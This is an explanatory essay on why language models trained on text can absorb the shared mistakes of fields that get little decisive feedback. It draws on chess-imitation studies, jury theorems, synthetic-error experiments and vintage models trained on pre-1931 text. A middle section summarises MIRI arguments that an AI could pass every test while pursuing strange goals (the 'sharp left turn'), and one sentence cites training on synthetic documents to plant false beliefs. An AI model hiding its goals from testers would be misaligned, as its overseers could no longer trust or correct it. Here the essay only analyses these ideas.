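# How language models inherit the mistaken consensus of fields without decisive feedback

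## How a model learns what a field believes

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of text. Companies build chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude by training such a program on a huge body of books, web pages and papers, then training it further to answer questions. Most of a chatbot's information about medicine or economics therefore comes from what people wrote about those subjects, including their mistakes. This hardly matters in fields where mistakes are found quickly and later writing corrects them, but in other fields the evidence arrives years late or never, and the text may contain the mistake without any correction.

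### What the training rewards

Pretraining, the first and largest stage, goes roughly as follows. The program gets the opening of a passage and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of one) that might come next. The training procedure looks up the token the author really wrote and charges a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Then it nudges the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, so that the penalty would have been slightly smaller, and moves on. *PretrainRL* (2026), a paper on factual errors in language models, gives the standard formula:

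Loss = − E [ Σᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁; θ) ]

Here xᵢ is the i-th token of a passage, θ stands for the parameters, and E is the average over the training text. The formula has no term for whether the passage is true. Suppose ten documents answer the same question, eight with the same wrong answer and two with the right one, and the surrounding words don't indicate which answer comes next. A model that gives the wrong answer 80% probability and the right one 20% has an average penalty of about 0.50. Swapping those probabilities raises the penalty to about 1.33, so training will push the model towards the wrong answer.

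Inheriting a field's mistaken consensus is different from the better-known problem of hallucination, where a model makes up a plausible falsehood. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved that a model fitted to text will produce some errors even if the text contains none. Their standard example is birthdays, which follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a freshly pretrained model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Those errors fill gaps in the text, but a model can also copy errors that are already there. Kalai and colleagues give that case one short paragraph, headed "garbage in, garbage out", with no formal treatment, because they think the point is self-evident.

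There is a reason to expect that learning to predict text favours truth. Careful authors tend to be careful throughout, so true statements cluster together. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes a toy world in which each training example makes two claims, and the truth of the first is a clue to the truth of the second. A model that tracks whether a passage is truthful predicts the second claim better, so training reinforces that tracking. The same paper cautions that in natural text, truth is correlated with style, topic and frequency. In a field with a shared mistake, the mechanism could even lead a model to favour the mistake over the truth, since the careful, well-edited sources are the ones that repeat it.

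In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small networks from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the wrong solutions contained random errors, the largest model in the main series (86 million parameters, tiny by current standards) put 59.0% of its probability on the correct solution, measured against every wrong solution the error generator could have produced. A model that merely reproduced the frequencies would have scored 50%. When the wrong solutions to each type of problem instead followed one consistent false rule, the correct solution got only 48.8%. Krestnikov attributes the small shortfall from 50% to the false solutions being slightly shorter. With the advantage for correct solutions gone, the model's preference depended on frequency. It favored the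 false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did.

Krestnikov acknowledges several limits. On the main set of problems, the smaller models didn't prefer the truth even to random errors. Models did prefer the truth to one single-rule error that was constructed differently. The experiments used synthetic arithmetic and algebra, apart from a check on Wikipedia paragraphs with the names swapped, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models. Still, the result suggests a parallel with a profession. The truth has a slight advantage over scattered mistakes but none over a mistake that everyone makes in the same way, much as pooling opinions cancels independent errors but leaves shared ones in place.

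### What happens after pretraining

A model's training text contains little or nothing from after its knowledge cutoff, the date when its developers stopped collecting text. A closed-book answer draws only on what the model learned in training. Many chatbots can also search the web before they answer, which may turn up a correction more recent than the cutoff. But a model may not follow the documents it finds. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites experiments from 2023 in which models judged whether one statement follows from another. The models relied partly on whether the conclusion had appeared in their training text and gave too little weight to the premise they were given.

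Preference fine-tuning is later training that makes a model more likely to give the answers that human or AI raters prefer, often using a reward model, which learns to predict the raters' scores. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that it reduces conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. A reasonably informed rater recognises those falsehoods, but a rater who shares an entire profession's mistake has no reason to give a lower score to an answer that repeats it.

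Exams have a similar weakness. Of the ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", which rewards a model for committing to an answer. When a profession is wrong about something, the people who write the answer key will usually be wrong too. Developers also train models on problems that a computer can mark, mostly in mathematics and programming, where the score does depend on being right. No such marking program exists for most questions in social policy.

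### Kind and wicked environments

People face the same difficulty, and psychologists have studied it for much longer. Decisive feedback helps people by showing soon and clearly whether a belief was right, as a lost game or a failed proof does. The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished kind from wicked learning environments in 2001, and *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) sharpened the distinction. Feedback in a kind environment is plentiful and accurate, and it connects outcomes to the judgments that led to them, while feedback in a wicked environment is poor, misleading or missing.

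Their example of a wicked environment involves a New York physician in the early twentieth century who was known for spotting typhoid before symptoms were obvious. He felt patients' tongues, going from bed to bed without washing his hands, and the patients he picked out came down with typhoid. Each case seemed to confirm his method, so more experience would only have made him more confident as he infected more patients.

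Hogarth and colleagues explain this by separating the setting where someone learns from the setting where they apply the lesson. If the two differ only by random noise, the learning environment is kind. If they differ systematically, it is wicked, and a larger sample might not help. A manager who hires only people with high test scores never finds out how the low scorers would have done, even after years of hiring. The usual way to improve a language model is to give it more text, but more text from a wicked field leaves out the same evidence.

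When can one trust an expert's intuition, then? Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuition goes wrong, and Gary Klein had spent much of his on firefighters and nurses whose intuition was superb. They set out to argue about it and found, to their surprise, that they mostly agreed. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, published in 2009, give two conditions:

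- The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning stable relationships between things the expert can observe and what happens next.
- The expert must have had an adequate chance to learn those cues, through long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

How confident the expert feels is not on the list. Kahneman and Klein consider it an unreliable guide.

A chess player meets both conditions. The rules never change, and every game ends in a result. Kahneman and Klein cite an estimate that a master has learned to recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns over years of serious play. A weather forecaster works with far more uncertainty and still does well. *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (Didau, 2015) quotes Hogarth's example of a kind environment, in which a meteorologist knows how weather systems develop, has plenty of current data and gets prompt, accurate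 feedback on her forecasts. Even so, forecasters predict temperature and rainfall better than hail.

The policy commentator gets much worse feedback. Someone who predicts that a reform will raise growth over ten years has to wait ten years, while many other things affect the economy, and nobody can observe the same country without the reform. Kahneman and Klein describe the feedback on such long-term judgments as "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". They cite Philip Tetlock's study of political and economic forecasting, in which highly educated specialists predicted distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers did. Kahneman and Klein blame the task, which they think is impossible, rather than the specialists. The specialists kept writing, and their work ends up in training text alongside the chess manuals.

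### How a mistake lasts

A consensus error is a false belief that most experts in a field hold at a given time. The same claim can be a consensus error in one decade and a well-known mistake a few decades later. The examples anyone can name with confidence are mostly old, because someone must first discover that the belief is false.

Baseball is a mild case. Kahneman and Klein, drawing on Michael Lewis's book *Moneyball*, describe scouts and managers who gave too much weight to whether a young player looked like a ballplayer and too little to things that mattered more. They made this mistake "despite ample opportunities" to learn better, in a sport that records nearly everything. Part of the reason may be the same as for Hogarth and colleagues' hiring manager. If every scout turns down a player because of his build, he leaves no professional record that could show they were wrong.

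The "hot stove" effect, which Hogarth and colleagues also describe, works in a similar way. People avoid an option that once turned out badly, so they never discover that the bad result was a fluke. The same can happen to a whole profession. Suppose an early trial of a treatment goes wrong. Doctors stop using the treatment, no new data come in, and students who have never seen it tried learn from textbooks that it is a bad treatment. This can go on for a very long time without anyone being stupid or dishonest. Tetlock needed about fifteen years to establish that his experts had no edge in long-range forecasting, even though he was deliberately studying the question. A belief that only a study of that length could refute can easily outlast the careers of the people who hold it if nobody runs the study.

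Kahneman and Klein observe that evidence that is "both redundant and flimsy" tends to make people overconfident. This problem is acute in training text. If a hundred textbooks repeat one weak experiment, a model learns to predict a hundred passages that together contain only one experiment's worth of evidence.

### "Reality hits back"

Whether AI will inherit such errors comes up indirectly in an argument about whether AI will share human values. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, each published a version in 2022. Yudkowsky's appears in *AGI Ruin*, MIRI's list of reasons to expect artificial general intelligence to end in disaster. He argues that questions about what the world is like have something like a single right answer, and that "when you have a wrong belief, reality hits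 back at your wrong predictions." Training can use those failed predictions to correct both the belief and the faulty way of forming beliefs that produced it. It has no similar way to correct values, because a system with strange goals can still predict everything perfectly and behave well in every test its makers think of.

Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem*, compares accurate and useful thinking to a well that systems slide into. Many different kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think, so capable systems end up thinking alike, but their goals remain "a free parameter". His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection shaped people only for reproductive success, yet once they were clever enough to understand this, they pursued other goals, going to the moon and inventing condoms. He expects a similar "sharp left turn" in AI, when a system's abilities start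 to work far outside the conditions of its training but its good behaviour does not extend that far.

Soares says he is summarising this view more than arguing for it, and that a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind. Yudkowsky acknowledges that evolution is a single data point, but thinks it carries a lot of weight. Others argue the opposite, that alignment generalises farther than capabilities. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review of the debate, sets out their case and traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise the AI.

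Most of that dispute is about values. The claim about beliefs usually goes unchallenged, but it needs a closer look when applied to a language model. Pretraining corrects a model's predictions by comparing them with the text. If a model is given the first half of a page from an old medical textbook and predicts that the second half will give the modern view, that prediction is wrong, and training will correct the model towards the textbook's mistake.

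In another entry on the MIRI list, Yudkowsky similarly argues that human raters make regular, predictable errors, so the best model of their answers includes those errors. The same reasoning applies to experts who write books.

This is consistent with his argument, which is about systems powerful enough to act in the world and learn from what happens. He doubts that anyone could build one purely by imitating human words. His opening example is AlphaZero, which learned Go by playing against itself, and each game gave it a clear result to learn from. A good enough predictor might also infer the truth from text alone, by detecting that a field's claims conflict with its own published data or with what statisticians know. His argument leaves open what would correct a belief that a model picked up from text in a field that seldom gets decisive feedback.

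As models improve, their answers may converge on the truth, even where most of the experts they learned from were wrong, or they may converge on majority opinion, matching the field's views more and more closely. On most questions the two outcomes look identical because the experts are usually right. Telling them apart requires a question on which later evidence has shown the majority to be wrong, and preferably a model whose knowledge cutoff falls before that evidence appeared. If such a model, answering closed-book, favours the truth more than the writers of its time did, it learned something in training that they had missed. If its answers vary with the share of the text on each side, as they did under Krestnikov's consistent false rule, it is following the majority. A present-day model's answers are harder to interpret because it has usually seen both the mistake and the correction. For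 such a model, the informative cases are those where the old claim still outnumbers the correction in print, because once the correction has become the majority view, a right answer fits either outcome.

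## Chess models that outplay the players they copied

The clearest case of a model surpassing everyone it imitated comes from chess. In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained three small language models on records of online games between weak players. Two of the three played better than anyone in their training data. Zhang and colleagues call this transcendence, which requires a model's average score to beat that of the best single expert it learned from.

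The models learned from games played on Lichess, a free chess site that recorded about a billion games between January and October 2023. Each model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000, 1,300 or 1,500. It had 50 million parameters and learned to predict the next character of a game written in standard notation, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6". It was not shown a board, told the rules or rewarded for winning.

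Zhang and colleagues first measured the strength of Stockfish, a chess engine, at three weakened settings by having it play bots on Lichess. Its ratings were about 1,550, 1,840 and 2,140. Each model then played 100 games against each setting, forfeiting any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five tries. The models with cutoffs of 1,000 and 1,300 both reached about 1,500. This put the model with the 1,000 cutoff nearly 500 points above the best player it had copied, a lead that should give it more than 90% of the points in a match. The model with the 1,500 cutoff did not surpass the players it had copied.

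### Why the likeliest move works like a vote

The improvement depended on a setting called temperature. Once a language model has assigned its probabilities, a separate step picks one of the possible continuations. In the usual version, the program raises each probability p to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

P(move) = p(move)^(1/T) / Σ p(each move)^(1/T)

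A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures widen the gaps between them, and near zero the program almost always picks the most likely move.

Suppose ten players face the same position. Four find the good move and six blunder, and the model has learned these proportions exactly. If it then plays the most common move, it will play the good one if the six blunders were all different, but it will blunder if all six players made the same mistake.

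| Temperature | Chance of the good move if the blunders split evenly over three moves | Chance of the good move if all six make the same blunder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 16% |
| 0.1 | 99.7% | 1.7% |

Lowering a chess model's sampling temperature makes it favor the move most common among the players it copied. If four players in ten choose the good move, the model will usually play it when the other six each choose a different move, but almost never when those six agree on a worse one.

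Zhang and colleagues prove that without this step transcendence is impossible in their setting. At a temperature of 1, a perfectly trained model behaves like someone who picks a player at random for each move and copies that player, so its average score is the average of the players' scores, which can't be higher than the best of them. At low temperatures, the model beats the best player if and only if always choosing the most popular move would score higher on average than that player. The paper gives two cases where this is guaranteed. In one, a single expert knows the best answer but answers at random some fraction of the time. In the other, each of several experts is perfect in one area and guesses at random everywhere else. The proofs assume that every expert faces the same mix of questions and supplies an equal share of the answers. Both cases also assume that mistakes are random, which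 isn't true of consensus errors.

The games fit this explanation fairly well. Across 100 games by the model with the 1,000 cutoff, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised its estimated chance of winning per position only from 37.8% to 40.0% on average, but by more than five points in some positions. A weak player often plays reasonably until one blunder, and if different players blunder in different places, a vote removes most of those mistakes. Lower temperatures also improved several ordinary language models' scores on a reading test.

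Zhang and colleagues attribute the effect's disappearance at 1,500 to a lack of diversity. In positions common enough to measure, the stronger players' moves varied less. They suggest that a player rated 1,000 may resemble a 1,500 player with random errors added, while a 1,500 player doesn't resemble a 2,000 player in the same way. That is plausible, but a network this small, playing without a board, may be unable to get much beyond 1,500 whatever it learns from. The diversity measurements don't rule that out.

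Chess models can also play much worse than the players they copy. *CHSM8* (2026) describes a chess model rated about 1,890 that its developers trained further on the games of individual players, ten current stars and four historical ones. The model's accuracy in predicting a player's moves improved by at most 3.2 percentage points, and its rating stayed within 40 points of where it started, hundreds of points below a top grandmaster's. Game records leave out the calculation behind a grandmaster's moves.

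### One hundred and one advisers

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published what is now called his jury theorem. It applies to a group voting between two answers, one of them right. If each voter has the same chance of being right, above one half, and one voter being right doesn't make another more or less likely to be right, then the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the group grows.

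If 101 advisers are each right 60% of the time, about 61 of them are right on a typical question, with a standard deviation of about five. The majority is wrong only when 50 or fewer are right. That is about two standard deviations below the average, so the majority is right about 98% of the time.

Now suppose the advisers all trained at the same school, which taught them a doctrine that is false on some subjects. On 30% of questions the doctrine misleads them, and each adviser is right only 20% of the time. On the remaining 70% each is right 77% of the time. The average is still 60%:

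0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 77% ≈ 60%

Tested one at a time, the advisers would do as well as the independent group. But their majority vote is right only about 70% of the time, because it is almost always wrong on questions where the doctrine misleads them and almost always right on the rest. Hiring ten thousand more advisers wouldn't help. On the misleading questions, one adviser picked at random has a 20% chance of being right, which is better than the vote.

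This can happen even if the advisers never talk to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who never influence one another can still make the same mistakes because they share evidence, concepts or methods. It describes a newer theorem, by Dietrich and Spiekermann, that allows for this by letting the voters' reliability vary with the circumstances they share, as long as they tend to do well more often than badly. In a very large group, the majority's reliability then levels off at the probability that the shared circumstances point towards the truth, plus half the probability that they point neither way. The advisers don't quite meet the theorem's technical condition, which would require a reliability of 80% to occur at least as often as one of 20%. The same limit still applies, because the majority of a large enough group follows whichever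 answer the circumstances favour. For the advisers, that limit is 70%.

Chess players' mistakes are close to independent, probably in part because losing discourages some of the bad habits they share. A profession that rarely finds out whether it was right lacks that correction, so its literature will repeat more of the same mistakes, as advisers from one school would.

### When some writers know better

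People write more about some things than others, so a real body of text does not give every opinion equal weight. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked when this imbalance helps. They invented facts about fictional people and places, had simulated experts write paragraphs about them, and trained language models on those paragraphs. Since no real text mentioned these facts, the models could only have learned them from the experts.

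They first reproduced the chess effect, which they call skill denoising. Each expert had 20% of the facts right and random errors for the rest. A model trained on 100 such experts still got more than 80% of the facts right when it always gave its most likely answer.

Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that people outside a subject often share their misconceptions about it, which defeats a majority vote. A model can get around this by what they call skill selection, if people write mostly about what they know. Many people may be wrong about tax law, but tax lawyers write most of the text about it. For two experts, a and b, they prove that the model can beat both only if

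E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0

where r is how well each expert answers a question, g is the share of the text on that question that each one writes, and E is the average over questions. Roughly, whoever writes more about a question should also be the one more likely to be right. In the experiments, a model trained on enough experts got nearly everything right even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, as long as they wrote mainly about their own subjects.

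The same mechanism that protects a model from popular misconceptions pushes it towards a specialty's mistake when the whole specialty is wrong. The specialists who share the error write most of the text on the question, while a dissenter in another department might contribute one article, so the product in the formula is negative.

The third route in the taxonomy, skill generalization, is more promising. A model combines facts from different experts to reach an answer that none of them had. For example, one paper might describe how a trial chose its patients, and a statistics textbook might explain why that method distorts the result, without anyone having connected the two. Abreu and colleagues tested a simple version, with questions that required linking two facts known to different experts. The model answered 34% correctly, compared with 20% for the best simple shortcut, and more than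 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step. But the experts in this experiment made no false statements. Overturning a consensus would be harder because the training text would also contain many explicit statements of the wrong conclusion.

Zhang and colleagues describe the chess result as the removal of errors, and say it is not evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not.

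### Predicting more than the writers knew

Yudkowsky makes a bolder case for imitation in his 2023 essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. He argues that training on human text doesn't limit a model to the intelligence of the people who wrote it, because predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. For example, someone can easily multiply two large primes and publish the product followed by the primes, but a model that sees the product must factor it to predict what comes next, which may be beyond any human. Similarly, scientists writing the results section of a paper only had to run the experiment and record what happened, while the model has to predict the results from the description of the method.

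The 2026 blog post *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* applies this to medicine. Doctors seeing a new disease they don't understand record that a bat farmer came in with a cough and later developed a fever. A model can guess "fever" because coughs and fevers often appear together, but to predict many such records accurately it eventually needs something like a theory of the disease, which the doctors never had.

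The argument is strongest for text that records events. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, an earlier essay that makes a similar argument, uses the example of games between chess engines. Even if people typed up the games, predicting the moves requires engine-level chess. A system called Leela-CF came close to showing this in practice. *Chessformer* (2026) reports that it learned from games an earlier chess program had produced during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and that it became stronger than that program. Those games already reflected feedback from many wins and losses before Leela-CF learned to imitate them.

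Much of a profession's writing records opinions rather than outcomes, and a model predicts that writing best by reproducing what the profession believes. Even honest records of outcomes may not show which beliefs are right. The typhoid doctor described by Hogarth and colleagues could have kept perfect notes, and they would have shown that the patients he picked out fell ill. A model could predict those notes equally well by assuming that he had a gift for diagnosis or that he was infecting people. To favour the right explanation, it would need some detail on which the two differ, perhaps that his diagnoses came true most often when he had just left a typhoid patient. If nobody wrote down the order of his rounds, even a perfect predictor would have no evidence for choosing between them.

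Yudkowsky also distinguishes making an error from predicting one. An actress who knows someone well can guess which mistakes that person would make and perform them without being prone to them herself. Similarly, a model might be able to work out that a doctrine is false while still predicting it in textbooks. That would count as knowledge in some sense, but a patient who asks the model a question would still get the doctrine unless later training or a different prompt produced a different answer.

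Training may not produce this hidden knowledge at all. Several replies to the essay point out that a task's difficulty limits what training could reward but is weak evidence of what a particular model will learn. When a profession reasons its way to the same mistake every time, a model with limited capacity may predict the mistake most efficiently by learning the flawed reasoning. Training would favor learning a better theory as well only if that theory improved predictions elsewhere.

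### When the false text hangs together

The remaining argument for expecting models to learn the truth is based on compression. Predicting text well is mathematically equivalent to compressing it, and true statements should compress well because they are consistent with one another. One correct rule of arithmetic covers endless sums, while unrelated mistakes must each be stored separately. If training favours whatever takes the least space to store, it should favour the truth even when nobody marks answers as right or wrong.

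Toy experiments give this some support, though the separation of truth from falsehood seems to come late. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, a one-layer network memorised individual facts within a few steps but took much longer to learn to tell true statements from false ones. In full-sized models, progress isn't steady. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested versions of the open models OLMo3 and Apertus saved at many points during pretraining. In one test, the models saw labelled examples of obviously true and obviously false claims, then had to judge claims where appearances mislead, such as the true claim that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. The models switched back and forth between answering by what is true and by what sounds true. The larger OLMo3 model swung similarly in an arithmetic test, going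 from 81% correct to 0% and back to about 82% within a short stretch of training. Scores on common benchmarks stayed stable throughout. Larger models did better, but they swung in the same way on harder tasks.

In Krestnikov's experiments, the most direct test of the compression argument, small networks showed a modest preference for correct mathematics over random errors but none over one consistent false rule. When the training data had four random errors for every correct solution, the networks gave the correct one 36% of the probability, compared with the 20% it would have got if they had simply copied the frequencies. When the largest of the main networks had to write out its most likely solution, it got 52.8% of problems right after training on correct solutions mixed with random errors, but only 35.5% after training on correct solutions mixed with the false rule. Part of that gap is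 the voting effect again, because random errors split their share of the probability among different answers and a single rule doesn't.

Krestnikov first thought compression was the reason, but withdrew the claim after running better controls. If ease of storage were decisive, a false rule that required the network to memorise more numbers should have lost more ground to the correct answer. Krestnikov varied this number from 1 to 64, and the correct answer's share did not rise. Whether the network could predict the error mattered more. In another experiment, the wrong answers looked varied, but the last digit of one number in the problem determined which wrong answer appeared. Networks of up to about three billion parameters gave the correct answer 43–45% of the probability in this case, compared with 55–57% when the errors were random. The networks may have moved towards the false system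 or only become less sure of the right answer, and the data doesn't show which. The correct answer was still more probable than the wrong answer that the pattern selected.

A school of thought often works like that patterned error. Its followers' advice varies from case to case, but anyone who has learned the doctrine can predict it.

The result extends at least partly beyond arithmetic. Krestnikov also trained networks on Wikipedia paragraphs in which "Japan" replaced every "France" and "Tokyo" replaced every "Paris", mixed half and half with the originals. The networks chose the true version in 46–49% of pairs, which is about chance. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports a related finding in models that had already finished pretraining. After further training on synthetic documents that described a false fact as true, the models adopted the false belief most strongly when the documents agreed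 with one another and stated the claim directly. The documents' apparent realism mattered much less.

Real doctrines are rarely as isolated from other knowledge as these artificial ones, so a model may be able to detect conflicts with other text. One of Krestnikov's results may support this. When the false rule corrupted only the first multiplication and left the rest of the working correct, the largest of the main networks assigned 55.6% of the probability to the true solution. The other consistent rules had not produced even this small preference for the truth, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for it.

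## Models trained only on text from before 1900, 1913 or 1931

Most physicists in 1900 believed that light was a continuous wave travelling through an invisible medium called the ether, although experimental results that later counted against the ether were already in libraries. Researchers can recreate that situation by training a vintage language model, which is a model trained only on text from before a chosen date. If such a model's answers tend to reject the ether, either it picked up on evidence that most physicists missed or later text leaked into its training data.

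### The three models

The largest of the three, talkie, appeared in April 2026 and has 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). They stopped there because works up to the end of 1930 are in the public domain in the United States. They also trained a "modern twin" on web pages, with the same design and amount of computation, so differences between the two models should come from the text.

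*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters released in June. It was trained on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913, almost 98% of which came from books in Harvard's library. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained the third model, Machina Mirabilis, on text from before 1900. Luo and colleagues tested a version of it called GPT-1900, which has 3.29 billion parameters.

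Teaching a vintage model to hold a conversation can introduce modern influences. Levine and colleagues first trained talkie on question-and-answer pairs made from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then used a current Claude model to judge its answers and another to converse with it. They acknowledge that this shaped its behaviour. An earlier, smaller version of talkie answered in bulleted lists after this process.

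Luo and colleagues were stricter, keeping an example answer only if its words appeared in a particular passage from before 1914 or on a short list of grammatical words such as "the" and "thou". For GPT-1900, by contrast, modern language models wrote the example answers freely.

### Later text in the corpus

Levine and colleagues filtered their corpus with a program that looked for word sequences out of place before 1931, but it missed some. An early version of talkie correctly named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

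TypewriterLM was supposed to be trained only on text from before 1913, but it gave 1918 as the year Czechoslovakia became a republic. Luo and colleagues identified the likely source as *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882. The catalogue can date a whole series by its first year, so later volumes passed the date filter. An earlier version of the model described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because its training data included later volumes of the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which began in 1789.

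To estimate how common such leaks are, Luo and colleagues asked several vintage models about 1,744 historical events. Under strict marking, an answer had to give the right year and some correct detail that wasn't in the question. The conversational version of talkie did this for 34.5% of events before its cutoff and almost none after it. When the year wasn't required, the figures were 53.3% and 0.9%.

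Those low leak rates are weak evidence against leakage in models that recall little of anything. Before its conversational training, talkie passed the strict test on only 2.9% of pre-1931 events, although its training text presumably covered most of them. A model like that could have absorbed a good deal of later text and still have a low leak rate. Luo and colleagues add that leaked social values would be harder to detect than leaked events. The same is probably true of a leaked correction to a scientific doctrine, which may carry no date or famous name to identify it.

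### Measuring a model's surprise

Another check doesn't require the model to answer questions. Researchers give it a description of an event and measure how improbable it found the wording:

Bits per byte = − ln P(text) / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

P(text) is the probability the model gave to the whole description, and a byte is roughly one English letter. The top of the fraction is the penalty that pretraining reduces. Dividing it by ln 2 converts it into bits, and each extra bit means the model gave the text half the probability. Dividing by the number of bytes lets researchers compare models that split text into tokens differently.

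Luo and colleagues applied this to 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines, spanning 1700 to 2025. The table gives average surprise for the base models, before conversational training, and their scores on easy multiple-choice questions from school science. Guessing would get about 25% of those questions right.

| Model | Surprise at events before its cutoff | Surprise at events after its cutoff | Easy science questions right |
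|---|---|---|---|
| talkie (1930) | 1.138 | 1.605 | 55.8% |
| TypewriterLM (1913) | 1.235 | 1.604 | 43.3% |
| GPT-1900 | 1.455 | 2.038 | 36.7% |

Talkie's gap of 0.467 bits per byte adds up to about 28 bits over a 60-letter description. The model therefore gives the description of a typical later event a probability about 270 million times lower than that of an equally long description of an earlier one. Levine and colleagues ran a similar test on nearly 5,000 events from a *New York Times* feature. The probabilities talkie assigned fell for events after 1930, most sharply for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

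The cutoffs are real, although some later information leaks through. But a model's surprise at later events is weaker evidence about the doctrines it has absorbed. A sentence about a satellite launch in 1957 may be improbable because of its vocabulary alone, and in 1930 there was no consensus about the founding of the United Nations for a model to inherit. A better test for consensus errors would compare a model's surprise at the period's false claim with its surprise at the correct one, both written in the vocabulary of the period.

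### What the models repeat

Neither Levine and colleagues nor Luo and colleagues report a test focused on beliefs that later research overturned, such as discarded theories of disease. The published examples of TypewriterLM's answers mostly show everyday assumptions of the period stated as fact, rather than doctrines. One answer defines a wheel as "a circular disk, revolved by a locomotive", and another describes a coach as having two wheels and being pulled by two horses.

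*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a systematic test. It has 866 questions, with answers drawn almost entirely from texts of 1831 to 1930, and checks whether a model gives the authentic answer a higher probability than several wrong or anachronistic ones. On questions of knowledge and inference, the base version of talkie did so 44.0% of the time, against 34.1% for its modern counterpart. The two models share a design, so this is decent evidence that a model's training text determines which period's answers it rates as more probable. The gap was wider on filling in missing phrases (39.5% against 18.2%), but long answers give a model trained on old prose an advantage because of their style. Conversational training cut talkie's score on the knowledge questions to 25.1%.

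One question, about how much the British politician Thomas Babington Macaulay mattered to the rise of Western education in India, shows how hard it is to say what a period's consensus was. A British government commission wrote in 1882 that Macaulay's advocacy was decisive. The Indian historian Baman Das Basu, writing in 1922, credited Indians themselves, who had founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay's famous memorandum. The training data of a model trained mainly on books from an American university library will probably include more writers who agreed with the commission. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their corpus is centred on the United States and Britain. A vintage model inherits the consensus of people who published in English, in places whose books such libraries collected.

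Talkie's training text also mixes periods. Digital Humanities Now's *Are “Vintage LLMs” the start of a new humanistic field?* (2026) notes that 1930 is the text's cutoff, not the date of all of it. Texts supporting a medical theory that doctors abandoned in 1890 could still outnumber those supporting its replacement, and a model that repeated the old theory would be wrong even by the standards of 1930. Training on old text also doesn't reliably teach a model to tell one old decade from another. When Underwood and colleagues asked the conversational talkie to write as someone from a given year, a dating program placed its prose 12.6 years too late on average.

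### Asking for relativity

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, proposed a much harder test, in which a model trained on what people knew up to 1911 would try to come up with general relativity, which Albert Einstein completed in 1915. He meant it as a test of general-purpose AI, but it would also test whether a model can get past a mistaken consensus. Physicists in 1911 relied on Newton's law of gravity, and they had already reported in their journals that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit it.

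In 2026, the journal *Nature* reported on the first attempts, and *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) summarised the report in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*. Hla gave his pre-1900 model descriptions of phenomena scientists could already observe, including the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. He hoped it would arrive at quantum mechanics and relativity. Once, its output suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses. This is close to the light quanta Einstein used to explain the effect in 1905, and it contradicts what nearly every physicist believed in 1900.

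The model didn't develop the idea, and most of its attempts failed. It mainly produced plausible physics prose that didn't reflect how the phenomena were connected. It failed on general relativity even though Hla gave it one of Einstein's own starting points, the thought experiment of a person in a closed lift who can't tell gravity from acceleration. Even the pulses are hard to attribute to nineteenth-century text alone. If the version Hla questioned learned to converse from answers written by modern models, as GPT-1900 did, those answers may have introduced some modern physics.

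Failure doesn't prove much either. GPT-1900 answered 36.7% of easy school-science questions correctly and 23.9% of a harder set, which is no better than guessing. A model that weak was unlikely to reinvent physics, whatever its text contained. Levine and colleagues also tested whether vintage models could learn Python, a modern programming language, from a few examples in the prompt. The models wrote only one-line programs or slightly altered the examples. In the best case, given a function that shifted each letter of a message forward by five places, talkie wrote the function to undo it by changing a plus sign to a minus. Results improved slowly as the models got larger.

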